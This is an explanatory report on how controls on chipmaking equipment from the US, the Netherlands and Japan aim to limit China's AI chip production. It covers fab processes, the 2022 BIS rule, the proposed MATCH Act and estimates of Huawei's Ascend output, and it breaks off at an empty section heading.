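# Chipmaking equipment as leverage over China's AI chips: the market-share argument and the export controls

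## Why would a large share of the equipment market give countries leverage over AI chips?

Semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME) is the machinery used to make, test and package computer chips. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan sell most of it. China has spent heavily on building its own chip industry since the mid-2010s, but its factories mostly use machines from those three countries. Starting in 2019, Saif Khan and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that by blocking sales of the machines, the three governments could keep China dependent on imported advanced chips, including those that train and run AI systems. All three governments have since restricted equipment exports to China. Critics doubt that the restrictions are effective, and some think they mainly help Chinese toolmakers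 win customers.

### How a fab works

A fab is a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A chip may have dozens of layers, and the fab builds each one in roughly the same cycle (Khan, Mann and Peterson, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, 2021). A deposition tool lays a thin film on the wafer, and another machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography tool then shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and the fab dissolves the resist that the light has reached. An etching tool carves the pattern into the film underneath. Other machines clean and flatten the surface for the next layer, and inspection tools check the wafer for errors throughout.

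A node is a generation of this manufacturing process, labelled in nanometres (nm). Each new node fits roughly twice as many transistors into the same area as the one before, and a smaller label means a denser, more efficient chip.

Lithography largely determines which nodes a fab can reach. The two most advanced kinds of scanner are immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet), which projects light with a wavelength of 193 nm through a film of water, and EUV (extreme ultraviolet), which uses 13.5 nm light and can draw much finer lines in a single exposure. A fab without EUV can still print finer features than its immersion scanners can in one exposure by multipatterning, which means printing one layer in several exposures, but this adds steps. Khan (2021) notes in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that leads the industry, launched its 7 nm node with immersion scanners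 and brought in EUV for a later version. Khan treats 7 nm as the limit for immersion and 5 nm as the point where mass production requires EUV.

### Who sells the machines

The market-share figures behind the argument are several years old. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) put the combined share of world chipmaking equipment sales held by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands at over 90%, and China's share at about 2%. They took the combined figure from a 2016 US government market report and calculated China's share from Chinese companies' accounts. Khan put the shares of individual firms at 18% for Applied Materials (United States), 17% for ASML (Netherlands), 12% for Tokyo Electron (Japan), 12% for Lam Research (United States) and 6% for KLA (United States).

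The same five firms still lead, though in a different order. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts the world market that year at $136.2 billion. ASML came first with $27.5 billion, about a fifth of the total, and Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA completed the top five. China is the largest buyer. SEAJ (2026), the Japanese equipment makers' association, counted $49.3 billion of sales to China in 2025 out of $135.1 billion worldwide.

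### Why the total share is not the leverage

Leverage here means the ability to attach conditions to what another country does because it depends on your supplies. It exists when a buyer who is refused one type of tool cannot get an adequate substitute elsewhere. A share of the whole equipment market measures this poorly, because a fab needs a working machine of every essential type and cannot make up for a missing scanner by buying more etchers. CSET uses the term "chokepoint" for cases where the buyer has no adequate substitute because advanced production requires the tool and only a few suppliers in cooperating countries make it.

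Countries can have less leverage than their share of an equipment market suggests, as etching shows. In 2019 Chinese firms had under 1% of the market for tools that etch conductors and 2.9% for tools that etch insulators. But Khan and colleagues rated Chinese capability as high in dry etching, the kind that advanced nodes mostly use. The Chinese firm AMEC was already selling etchers that TSMC used at 7 nm and 5 nm, though not for the finest features, and the US government had taken dry etching tools off its export control list in 2016 because China had become competitive. Khan and colleagues identified only one etching chokepoint, atomic layer etching, a market of some hundreds of millions of dollars. By 2024 Chinese firms had 11% of the dry etching market, according to CSET, which also warns that market share is a lagging indicator and a bad guide to what a particular company can build.

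An endnote in Khan's 2021 brief lists four marks of a robust chokepoint: the item is tangible and hard to steal or copy; it is expensive; making it takes people with know-how they cannot easily write down; and few firms supply it, especially where high capital costs and economies of scale keep newcomers out. Because chip design software is not tangible, it may give the United States less leverage than the American market share of 96% suggests. Lin points out in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that software and designs are easier to transfer than machines.

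A large market share gives countries more leverage when buyers have no alternative supplier. ASML is the only seller of EUV scanners, so a fab that it turns away cannot buy one elsewhere. Each scanner costs around $150 million and contains some 100,000 parts, and ASML took a decade to get from its first sale in 2010 to a machine fit for mass production. Leverage is weaker in physical vapour deposition, which vaporises a material so that it condenses on the wafer. American firms held 86% of that market in 2024, but the Chinese firm NAURA held 10%, so a Chinese fab that loses its American supplier can still buy a machine, though it may be a worse one.

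The market for immersion scanners is almost as concentrated as the market for EUV scanners. Only ASML and Nikon of Japan mass-produce them, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *ArF immersion scanners*, so the Dutch and Japanese governments would both have to block exports to cut off supply. ASML is the only seller of EUV scanners, but it relies on a global research community and supply chain, according to CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. Its light source comes from a subsidiary in the United States, and its mirrors and lasers come from German firms. Khan therefore suggested that the US or German government could use these parts to restrict EUV exports if the Dutch government would not act.

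### The argument step by step

The first version of this argument appeared in December 2019 in CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*. The paper named lithography as China's primary chokepoint and deposition, etching and process control (inspection and measurement) as secondary ones. It also linked the idea to "weaponized interdependence", a term the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use for a state using its control over the hubs of a global network to cut off adversaries.

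1. Advanced AI needs chips made at or near the leading node.
2. Fabs at those nodes need tools that only firms in the three countries sell.
3. China cannot replace those tools soon.
4. If the three governments refuse together, China has to go on importing advanced chips.
5. The countries that sell China those chips can then set conditions on their use.

Older chips can perform the same calculations as new ones, so the argument that AI needs leading nodes is about cost. Khan estimated what AI computing would cost a country restricted to chips just outside each possible control threshold. With a 16 nm threshold, the best chips it could still get would cost five times as much as 5 nm chips, then the state of the art. With thresholds of 28 nm and 45 nm, they would cost 13 and 25 times as much. The estimates use the cost model in CSET's 2020 study *AI Chips*, which adds the cost of manufacturing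 a chip to the cost of running it for three years.

| Control threshold | Tools that fabs use at and below it | Cost of chips just outside it, relative to 5 nm | Chinese equipment spending affected (2021 projection) | Khan's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | Mostly immersion lithography | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective in the near term |
| 28 nm | Immersion lithography essential | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
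| 16 nm | Tools for advanced transistor structures | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm | EUV essential | Less than 2 times | $0 | Highly effective in the long term, but perhaps too limited in effect |

The bottom row matters because, although EUV is the purest chokepoint, denying it alone would have left China able to make 7 nm chips at less than twice the cost of the best available in 2021. Most of the leverage in Khan's scheme came from immersion scanners, which ASML and Nikon were still free to sell to China. Immersion scanners were also a larger market than EUV in 2019 ($5.8 billion against $3.1 billion). The leading node has since advanced, so a country stuck at 7 nm is further behind today than these multiples suggest.

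The multiples call for caution, partly because the model assumes the same number of transistors at every node and takes its specifications from a single 2016 Nvidia processor. It therefore leaves out whatever designers might gain by adapting a chip to an older process. Also, a multiple of five would be a heavy burden for a commercial AI industry but perhaps a bearable one for a state with a few military projects. Khan recognised part of this problem, and the brief proposed separate controls on electron-beam lithography to cover small runs of military chips. This technique draws patterns without a mask and is too slow for mass production.

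The claim that only three countries sell the necessary tools is strictly true of the most advanced scanners and of the machines that apply and develop resist for them, a market Japanese firms dominate. For other chokepoints, Khan's minimum group of countries is wider. It adds Taiwan for advanced ion implanters (which embed atoms in the silicon), the United Kingdom for atomic layer etching, and South Korea for the machines that flatten wafers and those that heat them rapidly. The three countries' combined share of "over 90%" therefore doesn't show which governments would have to agree.

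Khan expected that China would need at least a decade to build commercial EUV machines of its own and might never succeed. Khan and Flynn gave four reasons for doubting that China could build a full equipment industry: the waste that comes with central planning, a shortage of experienced engineers, the complexity of the machines, and the incumbents' head start. They added that Beijing was making little effort to build one. Of the first $12.7 billion from one national chip fund, 65% went to fabs and 8% to equipment and materials.

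That last point depended on a spending decision that Beijing has since changed. CSET reports that the fund's second phase was the main channel for state investment in toolmakers, and that Chinese analysts expect equipment, particularly lithography, to stay a priority in a third phase of more than $47 billion. The money had produced little progress in lithography by 2024. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main scanner maker, had planned to introduce a 28 nm immersion tool in 2021 or 2022. In 2024 it had 4% of the market for i-line tools, a much older kind, while ASML and Nikon still controlled the rest of the field.

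Supplier countries have to refuse sales jointly, because a buyer turned down by one will try another. Khan gives the example of satellites. When the United States restricted exports on its own, foreign firms began to build for the customers that American firms could no longer serve. Countries also have to enforce their restrictions. Licensing officers who judged applications case by case typically approved them, so Khan called for a presumption of denial, under which officers refuse unless there is a special reason to approve. To show that a cut-off can work, Khan and Flynn cited Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chip maker that was bringing a $6 billion fab into operation when the United States imposed strict controls on it in 2018. American and Dutch equipment firms withdrew their support staff, and the company halted production. The case is informative but narrow, because Fujian Jinhua was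 a newcomer still installing its machines. An established chipmaker with trained engineers and spare parts would probably have lasted longer.

The last step is to use China's dependence on foreign chips to set conditions on their sale. The Netherlands and Japan sell the tools, but the firms that make advanced chips are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so those three countries would have to decide which Chinese buyers get them. CSET acknowledged that Taiwan in particular might be reluctant. Khan and Flynn wanted chips to keep flowing to China for peaceful commercial use, but not to the military or the surveillance apparatus. Their reason was practical: if foreign chips became scarce, Chinese buyers would turn to Chinese fabs and fund their improvement. They therefore thought that controls on chips might be inadvisable until the equipment controls had succeeded in limiting China's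 capacity.

### Khan's three options

Khan's 2021 brief set out three ways to control chipmaking equipment. The simplest covers lithography alone. Scanners are highly specific to particular nodes, so officials can choose which nodes to restrict, and a Chinese fab that cannot get scanners for a node has no reason to buy the other machines for the same production line. Only the United States, the Netherlands and Japan need to take part. But the Dutch government might decline, which would leave the policy with little effect.

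For that case, Khan proposed controlling chokepoints other than lithography, chiefly atomic layer etching, advanced ion implanters, and measurement and inspection tools. The United States and Japan could lead, and Khan thought Japan would be the more willing partner. But many of these machines are used at several nodes, which makes the rules harder to write, and Chinese toolmakers had their best prospects in this part of the industry. Khan expected that such controls would need a more advanced threshold and might work for a shorter time.

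The broadest option covers every chokepoint. It is the most complicated to administer, but Khan gave two arguments for it. The first is diplomatic. The United States makes no advanced scanners, so under a lithography-only policy the Dutch and the Japanese would bear the direct cost, while a broader policy would put American sales at stake too. Second, if only lithography were controlled, China could spend billions of dollars a year on that single problem, import everything else, and build new fabs as its scanners improved. Replacing all the chokepoint tools at once would be far more daunting, and Khan thought China might balk at the expense and settle for importing chips. The rules the three governments later adopted are closest to this option.

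### The forecast for a 45 nm control

Khan and Flynn estimate that under the most sweeping threshold, with the three countries denying China lithography tools for 45 nm and below, Chinese firms' share of world fab capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%. Adjusted for quality, it would fall from 3% to 0.2%. The first measure counts wafers processed per month, while the second counts the transistors on those wafers. Counting transistors gives advanced fabs far more weight, which is why the adjusted share falls by more than nine-tenths and the unadjusted share by less than a third.

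For their forecast, Khan and Flynn simply took an industry database of fabs from May 2019 and removed all the capacity of Chinese firms at 45 nm and below. They set no date for the loss. They expected it to happen gradually, as imported machines wore out and foreign suppliers stopped repairing them, and they assumed that Chinese companies could not keep the machines running by themselves. The starting figure is also rough, because the database included nodes that fabs had only planned, and Khan and Flynn counted each site as if it made only its most advanced chips.

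Khan was more guarded a year later, writing in the 2021 brief that China's advanced capacity would "freeze in place or even shrink" and treating the failure of existing machines as a more speculative possibility. Khan rated a 45 nm threshold as only moderately effective in the near term, because SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, already had substantial capacity at 40 nm. The forecast is better read as an upper limit on what denial could achieve if nobody in China learned to maintain or replace a scanner. Khan and Flynn also expected toolmakers to lose little revenue in the long run, since fabs elsewhere would buy the machines instead.

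### The 2026 version of the case

More recent writing gives another reason to value a concentrated supply chain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines what governments would need if they one day decided to restrain advanced AI everywhere, including at home. It considers an international ban on training AI systems with more than a set amount of computing. To enforce the ban, governments would gather AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and track each new chip from the factory to make sure it goes nowhere else.

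Tracking new chips is feasible while only a few fabs can make them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, describes a supply chain that is still very narrow. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, three firms make most of the high-speed memory in them, and ASML remains the only source of EUV machines. The main exception is China's Huawei, whose Ascend chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025.

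Barnett recommends export controls on equipment to stop the ability to make AI chips from spreading to more countries. At a minimum, Barnett wants the machines to go only to places likely to comply with a future inspection regime. Khan wanted China to keep buying chips from abroad, so any advanced Chinese fab counted as a loss. Barnett's plan instead relies on an agreement between the United States and China, and a Chinese fab that admitted inspectors would harm that plan much less than one that refused them. The two arguments support the same policy for now, because both favour keeping the number of advanced fabs small. Barnett considers this easier than tracing chips already in circulation, but thinks losing control over new production would be hard to reverse.

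## What have the United States, the Netherlands and Japan controlled?

The controls began with EUV scanners, which only ASML sells. In 2019 the Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block their sale to China, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an overview from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. ASML has never shipped one there, as Stanciuc notes in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). China could still buy immersion scanners, and so could still reach the 7 nm node.

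More than forty states have coordinated export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement since 1996. It works by consensus and Russia is a member, so there is little scope for adding new controls, as IAPS points out. The three governments have therefore relied on national rules and on persuading each other.

### The American rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued its main rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, on 7 October 2022. BIS wrote that China was using advanced chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and run surveillance. It said it meant to limit China's ability to make such chips as well as to buy them.

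BIS created a new category of controlled equipment, 3B090, with eleven entries, all for deposition tools. Most of these tools are for the tiny metal contacts and wiring in advanced chips. One entry covers machines that can use tungsten or cobalt to fill, without gaps, a hole less than 40 nm wide and over five times as deep as it is wide. The category contains no scanners, which made it easier for the United States to act alone, since American firms are strong in deposition and make no advanced scanners.

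The rule's wider reach comes from its controls on fabs. An exporter needs a licence to send any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knows that it will help to develop or produce chips at a fab in China that makes any of the following:

- logic chips (processors) at 16/14 nm or below, or with transistors that are not flat
- NAND memory, used for storage, with 128 or more layers of cells
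- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less (half the distance between repeated features)

An exporter needs a licence to send chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology to a Chinese fab even if the exporter does not know what the fab makes. BIS also required a licence for any item that will help to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China. It therefore began controlling American components for Chinese toolmakers at the same time as American tools for Chinese fabs.

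The 16/14 nm threshold resembles the 16 nm one in Khan's 2021 brief, but BIS applied its thresholds mainly to the buyer. Khan proposed thresholds for the tools themselves, so that no buyer in China could get a scanner suited to a restricted node. The same immersion scanner can serve a 28 nm production line and, with multipatterning, a 7 nm one, so a control based on the buyer depends on what the exporter knows about the factory. BIS advised exporters to ask for a statement of end use and check it against other available information. This is a much weaker safeguard than refusing to sell the machine to anyone in China, and it allowed purchases that later became controversial.

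BIS also restricted "US persons", which include American citizens, permanent residents and companies. From 12 October 2022, they needed a licence to ship foreign-made items to a fab above the thresholds, to help others ship them, or to service them there, even when the items were outside US jurisdiction. For machines that match the 3B090 list, they needed a licence whatever the fab made. The legal basis was a 2018 law that lets the government control Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction. BIS argued that advanced chips can contribute to such weapons, and that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes it hard for a supplier to tell where its goods will end up.

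Licensing officers were to apply a presumption of denial, as Khan had recommended. BIS made an exception for fabs in China owned by companies from the United States or listed partner countries. For those, officers would decide case by case, considering the level of technology, the fab's customers and its compliance plans.

### How American rules reach a foreign machine

A Dutch immersion scanner bound for a Chinese fab that makes 7 nm processors, for example, ships from the Netherlands, so US law covers it only if something ties it to the United States, which two rules can do.

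Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made scanner is subject to US export rules if American content makes up more than a set share of its value. The controls on advanced fabs then apply to it as they would to an American tool. This rule does not cover a scanner with less American content.

The foreign direct product rule can cover a scanner with no American parts if the scanner is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Each version of the rule also applies only to certain goods, destinations or buyers. In 2022 BIS wrote one version for advanced chips and computers going to China, another for goods that would help build or run Chinese supercomputers, and a third for goods that would go to 28 listed Chinese organisations or help make things for them. The Dutch scanner is not a chip or a computer, so it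 would need an American licence under these provisions only if the seller knew, for instance, that the fab would use it to make supercomputer parts or chips that a listed organisation had ordered.

If neither rule applied, American law allowed ASML to ship the scanner, but no American employee could help install or repair it without a licence. The restriction on US persons thus put some pressure on foreign toolmakers even when US export rules did not cover their machines.

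BIS can write the foreign direct product rule more broadly. IAPS gives the example of a Japanese toolmaker that would need an American licence to ship a relevant tool to China because it made the tool using American machines, software or chips. Very few tools would be exempt from such a rule, since almost every modern machine contains chips and almost every chip is made using some American software or equipment. The main dispute over the bill now before Congress is whether Washington should use this power against close allies.

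### What the allies did, and the gaps that remain

The Netherlands and Japan have also set controls on chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government criticised the American restrictions in 2023 but introduced controls on ASML's advanced machines that year and has tightened them several times since, as Stan reports in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026). These controls covered some of the DUV scanners that the 2019 decision had not restricted.

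The allies' cooperation matters more than the American list in this part of the market because the only established suppliers are ASML, which is Dutch, and Nikon, which is Japanese. IAPS credits close work with the Dutch and Japanese governments for denying China the most important tools. It considers the controls strongest for types of machine that have never reached China, such as EUV. Some Chinese buyers can still legally buy older immersion models that are capable of advanced work.

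The bill before Congress is a fair guide to the other gaps, because its sponsors wrote it to close them. Besides immersion scanners, they single out cryogenic etchers, which carve very deep holes at low temperature, and tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that join stacked chips. They also cite an equipment category, 3B993, that did not exist in the 2022 rule, so BIS has evidently added to its list since then. Servicing is another gap, because a ban on new scanners has little effect on the ones already in China if the manufacturer's engineers keep maintaining them.

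### The MATCH Act

Members of the House introduced the bill on 2 April 2026, and four senators, two from each party, introduced a Senate version on 13 April. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would require "countrywide controls", so officials would have to refuse licences for covered equipment going anywhere in China. The only exclusion is for existing fabs owned by companies based outside China and the other "countries of concern".

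The bill defines a tool as a chokepoint unless a country of concern already makes it with capabilities comparable to the market leader's and in volumes that could meet 75% of demand from all such countries. Capabilities are comparable if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use the tool as the market leader's. This test is broader than CSET's, which depends on whether the buyer has any adequate substitute. If a Chinese deposition tool works well enough for a Chinese fab but TSMC would never choose it, the fab has an adequate substitute, yet the equivalent American tool would still be a chokepoint under the bill. The test is also based on conditions on the day the bill becomes law, so later Chinese progress would not by itself remove a tool from the list.

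The ban would cover every immersion scanner, whatever the result of that test. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a statement from the office of the bill's House sponsor, confirms that the ban would apply to tools for older chips as well as advanced ones. This is close to the broadest of Khan's thresholds, 45 nm, where immersion scanners come into use.

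The bill would also bar particular companies from access to anything under US jurisdiction. The ban would cover Chinese toolmakers and all facilities of Huawei, Hua Hong, SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, including facilities that make only older chips. It would extend to subsidiaries, affiliates and firms that have joint ventures or research agreements with any of these companies, which would make it harder for a listed company to buy through a related one.

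The definition of servicing is unusually broad and covers installation, repair, calibration, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether at the fab or remotely. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that DUV scanners need constant attention from the engineers who build them, and that ending that support could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Khan and Flynn made the same assumption when they forecast that China's advanced capacity would gradually decline. It is uncertain how long Chinese engineers could keep the machines running with salvaged or locally made parts.

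The timetable for allies is tight:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State Departments list the covered equipment and facilities. Talks with allied governments start at once.
2. Within 150 days, the departments certify for each supplier country either that it has adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy has failed.
3. If an ally is taking concrete steps, they can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
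4. If diplomacy has failed, Commerce must impose American controls on that country's equipment, either directly or by restricting the parts that go into it. It can lift them if the ally later adopts its own.

The bill would make the last step possible by lowering the de minimis threshold to zero. The Dutch scanner in the earlier example would then come under American jurisdiction if it contained a single American part, or even a foreign chip presumably designed or made with American technology.

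In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the bill's sponsors argue that chipmaking tools support China's military modernisation and that American and allied firms should face the same rules. The second point has some merit on grounds of fairness, and it reflects the problem that Khan illustrated with satellites. The bill describes a negotiated agreement, with positive incentives for allies, as the best and most sustainable way to align controls. A fixed deadline gives allies a reason to negotiate, but it leaves little time for governments that have to change their regulations and answer to their parliaments.

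The Dutch government objects mainly to the US claim of authority over Dutch exports. Stanciuc reports that its foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and that, if Congress passed it, the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it. Ten Dutch lawmakers then submitted a motion to have the European Commission publicly reject the extraterritorial provisions, according to *Roundup* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Major EU governments and the Commission have backed the Dutch position, and The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) describes preparations in Brussels for a trade confrontation. ASML also argues that lost sales would help its Chinese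 rivals advance faster.

The MATCH Act had not become law by 5 December 2026. Congress was trying to attach it to the annual defence bill and hold a final vote before the holiday recess, as 葉 reports in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so Sjoerdsma made removing the act from this year's bill the main Dutch priority. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip export measures for the package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support improves the prospects for export controls in the package generally, though the main measure he backed concerns Nvidia's chips. The White House has told the EU that the MATCH Act is Congress's own initiative, according to a European official in 葉's report.

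### The proposal and the law

Khan and Flynn wanted to deny China chipmaking equipment so that it would keep buying foreign chips, and then to attach conditions to those sales. The United States has followed this plan for equipment but departed from it for chips.

| | CSET's proposal (2020–21) | BIS rule of October 2022 | MATCH Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Joint denial of chokepoint tools for chosen nodes | Denial of listed deposition tools, and of any US-controlled item for advanced Chinese fabs | Denial of chokepoint tools to almost all of China, including every immersion scanner |
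| Allies | Agree on controls together | Not bound, though Americans may not help their firms supply advanced fabs without a licence | Adopt equivalent controls within 150 days or face American ones |
| Advanced chips | Sell for civilian use, refuse for military use and surveillance | Presumption of denial above set performance levels | Not covered |

BIS restricted advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in the same rule, and the chip controls took effect two weeks after the first equipment controls. Khan and Flynn had been inclined to wait to restrict chips until the equipment controls had limited China's chipmaking capacity.

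The two approaches differ on whether conditions can work. Selling chips only for civilian use makes sense if the seller can tell civilian buyers from military ones and find out when a chip changes hands. BIS's remarks about military-civil fusion suggest that it doubted this. If BIS was right, Khan and Flynn's conditions would have been hard to enforce, and refusing to sell the chips was safer. But a country that expects a refusal whatever it does has no reason to accept limits on how it uses the chips. Denying China both machines and chips can therefore hold it back, but doesn't provide leverage to set conditions.

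Washington now decides case by case whether to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind its Blackwell chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Officials therefore have some room again to ask for something in return. Congress is moving the other way. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the measures Scott approved, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would require officials to refuse licences for equipment, so a president could not offer China immersion scanners in exchange for a concession. That bill's conditions apply to the Netherlands and Japan, whose toolmakers depend on American parts and technology.

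## Have the equipment controls limited China's output of AI chips?

China's output of AI chips is much smaller than that of American companies. IAPS expects China's domestic production in 2026 to be only 1–2% of what US companies produce. It states this as a number of chips and doesn't explain how it reached the figure. The most detailed independent estimate comes from Epoch AI, which compares one company from each country. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, about a quarter of the 5.9 million it expects Nvidia to make. But Nvidia's chips are far more powerful, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. The IAPS percentage is therefore plausible only as a measure of computing power.

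### How analysts estimate the output

Epoch AI started from memory. An AI chip needs fast memory beside the processor, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM chips stacked on top of one another. Chinese firms cannot yet make much of it. Epoch AI estimated how many Ascend chips each source of memory could support in 2026:

- 750,000 with a slower type of memory that Chinese firms already make in volume
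- 430,000 with foreign HBM that Huawei had left from stockpiling and smuggling up to the end of 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM

Epoch AI put both companies on one scale by dividing each model's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Huawei's output equals about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share would reach 6%. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors. The comparison also somewhat overstates Huawei's computing power, since its software is less mature and its chips probably achieve less of their peak speed than Nvidia's do.

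The two estimates are closer than they look. About 990,000 of the Ascend chips use memory that Chinese firms could supply. Each is roughly half as fast as an H100, so together they equal about 2% of Nvidia's output in computing power. IAPS may have counted only chips that China can make without foreign parts.

Huawei is also only part of the Chinese industry. The market research firm IDC counted 1.65 million AI cards from Chinese vendors in 2025, about 812,000 of them Huawei's, according to SemiWiki's *Beijing pushes domestic chips over foreign tech to cut dependence*. Cambricon wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. If Huawei accounts for 80% of the computing power China produces, as Epoch AI assumes, the whole Chinese industry would reach about 5% of Nvidia's output and a smaller share of all US companies' output.

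Past estimates varied widely. US officials thought Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips on its own in 2025, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a bipartisan report from the House Select Committee on the CCP in October 2025. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put the number at 805,000, including chips with silicon from TSMC. They forecast fewer than a million for 2026 because HBM would run short, and they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading AI models. Huawei has since designed a chip around slower memory, and that chip makes up half of Epoch AI's total.

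### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips without EUV

SMIC makes Huawei's advanced chips with immersion scanners and multipatterning. The finest parallel lines an immersion scanner can print in one exposure repeat about every 80 nm, but the finest wiring in a 7 nm chip repeats about every 40 nm. The simplest form of multipatterning splits the pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer with fresh resist, and prints the lines in between. The second exposure has to land within a few nanometres of the right place, or neighbouring wires may touch.

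Self-aligned double patterning makes the spacing less dependent on a second exposure:

1. The fab prints widely spaced lines in a temporary material.
2. A deposition tool covers them with a thin, even film.
3. An etcher removes the film from the flat surfaces and leaves it on the sides of each line.
4. The fab strips away the original lines. Two thin walls now stand where each line was, so the pattern has twice as many lines at half the spacing.
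5. An etcher carves this pattern into the layer underneath.
6. Further exposures cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

Repeating the second, third and fourth steps halves the spacing again, which lets a fab go beyond 7 nm with the same scanner.

Each extra pass takes up time on scanners, etchers and deposition tools, so the same machines process fewer wafers per month. It also adds another chance for a particle or misalignment to ruin a chip. If each pass spoiled 1% of the chips, thirty extra passes would spoil about a quarter of them. TSMC and Samsung moved to EUV because it images fine structures more reliably, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. An Ascend chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, compared with about three months for chips on similar nodes at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12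 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Multipatterning probably accounts for only part of that difference.

Even so, SMIC keeps improving. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a phone processor made on N+3, SMIC's newest process. The processor is denser than its predecessors but still much less efficient than global competitors' processors. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its Rubin chips. It expects SMIC's next process to be about 20% denser, and expects SMIC to produce nothing denser than a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade.

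### From wafers to finished chips

A rough calculation based on outside analysts' estimates shows that Huawei's output of its current Ascend 950 depends heavily on yield, the share of chips that work.

1. **Wafers:** Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. In their baseline, Ascend chips take up to 20,000 of these, or 240,000 a year.
2. **Dies per wafer:** A die is a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer. The Ascend 950 has two processor dies of about 400 mm² each, and a standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 143 of them.
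3. **Yield:** Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of SMIC's phone processors work, at 137 mm² each. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. With defects equally common, about 35% of the 400 mm² dies would work, or 50 per wafer.
4. **Packaging:** Those 50 dies make 25 pairs. If 80% survive packaging, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascend chips, each wafer yields 20 finished chips.

That makes 4.8 million chips a year, over four times the number of Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects. SMIC would need only about 4,500 wafers a month to make the expected number, so the shortage would be in memory rather than fab capacity. Patel and colleagues came to the same conclusion.

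But if only 40% of the phone processors worked, the yield of the larger dies would fall to about 7%, and the same 240,000 wafers would produce just under a million chips. Designers can rescue some flawed dies by switching off the bad sections, but fab capacity could still become the tighter limit. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than China's ability to design chips. Huawei has secured 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity and Cambricon 11%, according to TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, and Huawei's share also has to cover its phones.

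Huawei probably made its dies smaller to improve yield. The previous model, the 910C, used two dies of about 665 mm² each, but TSMC had made many of those dies. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, only about 18% of dies that size would work.

### How Chinese firms kept buying tools

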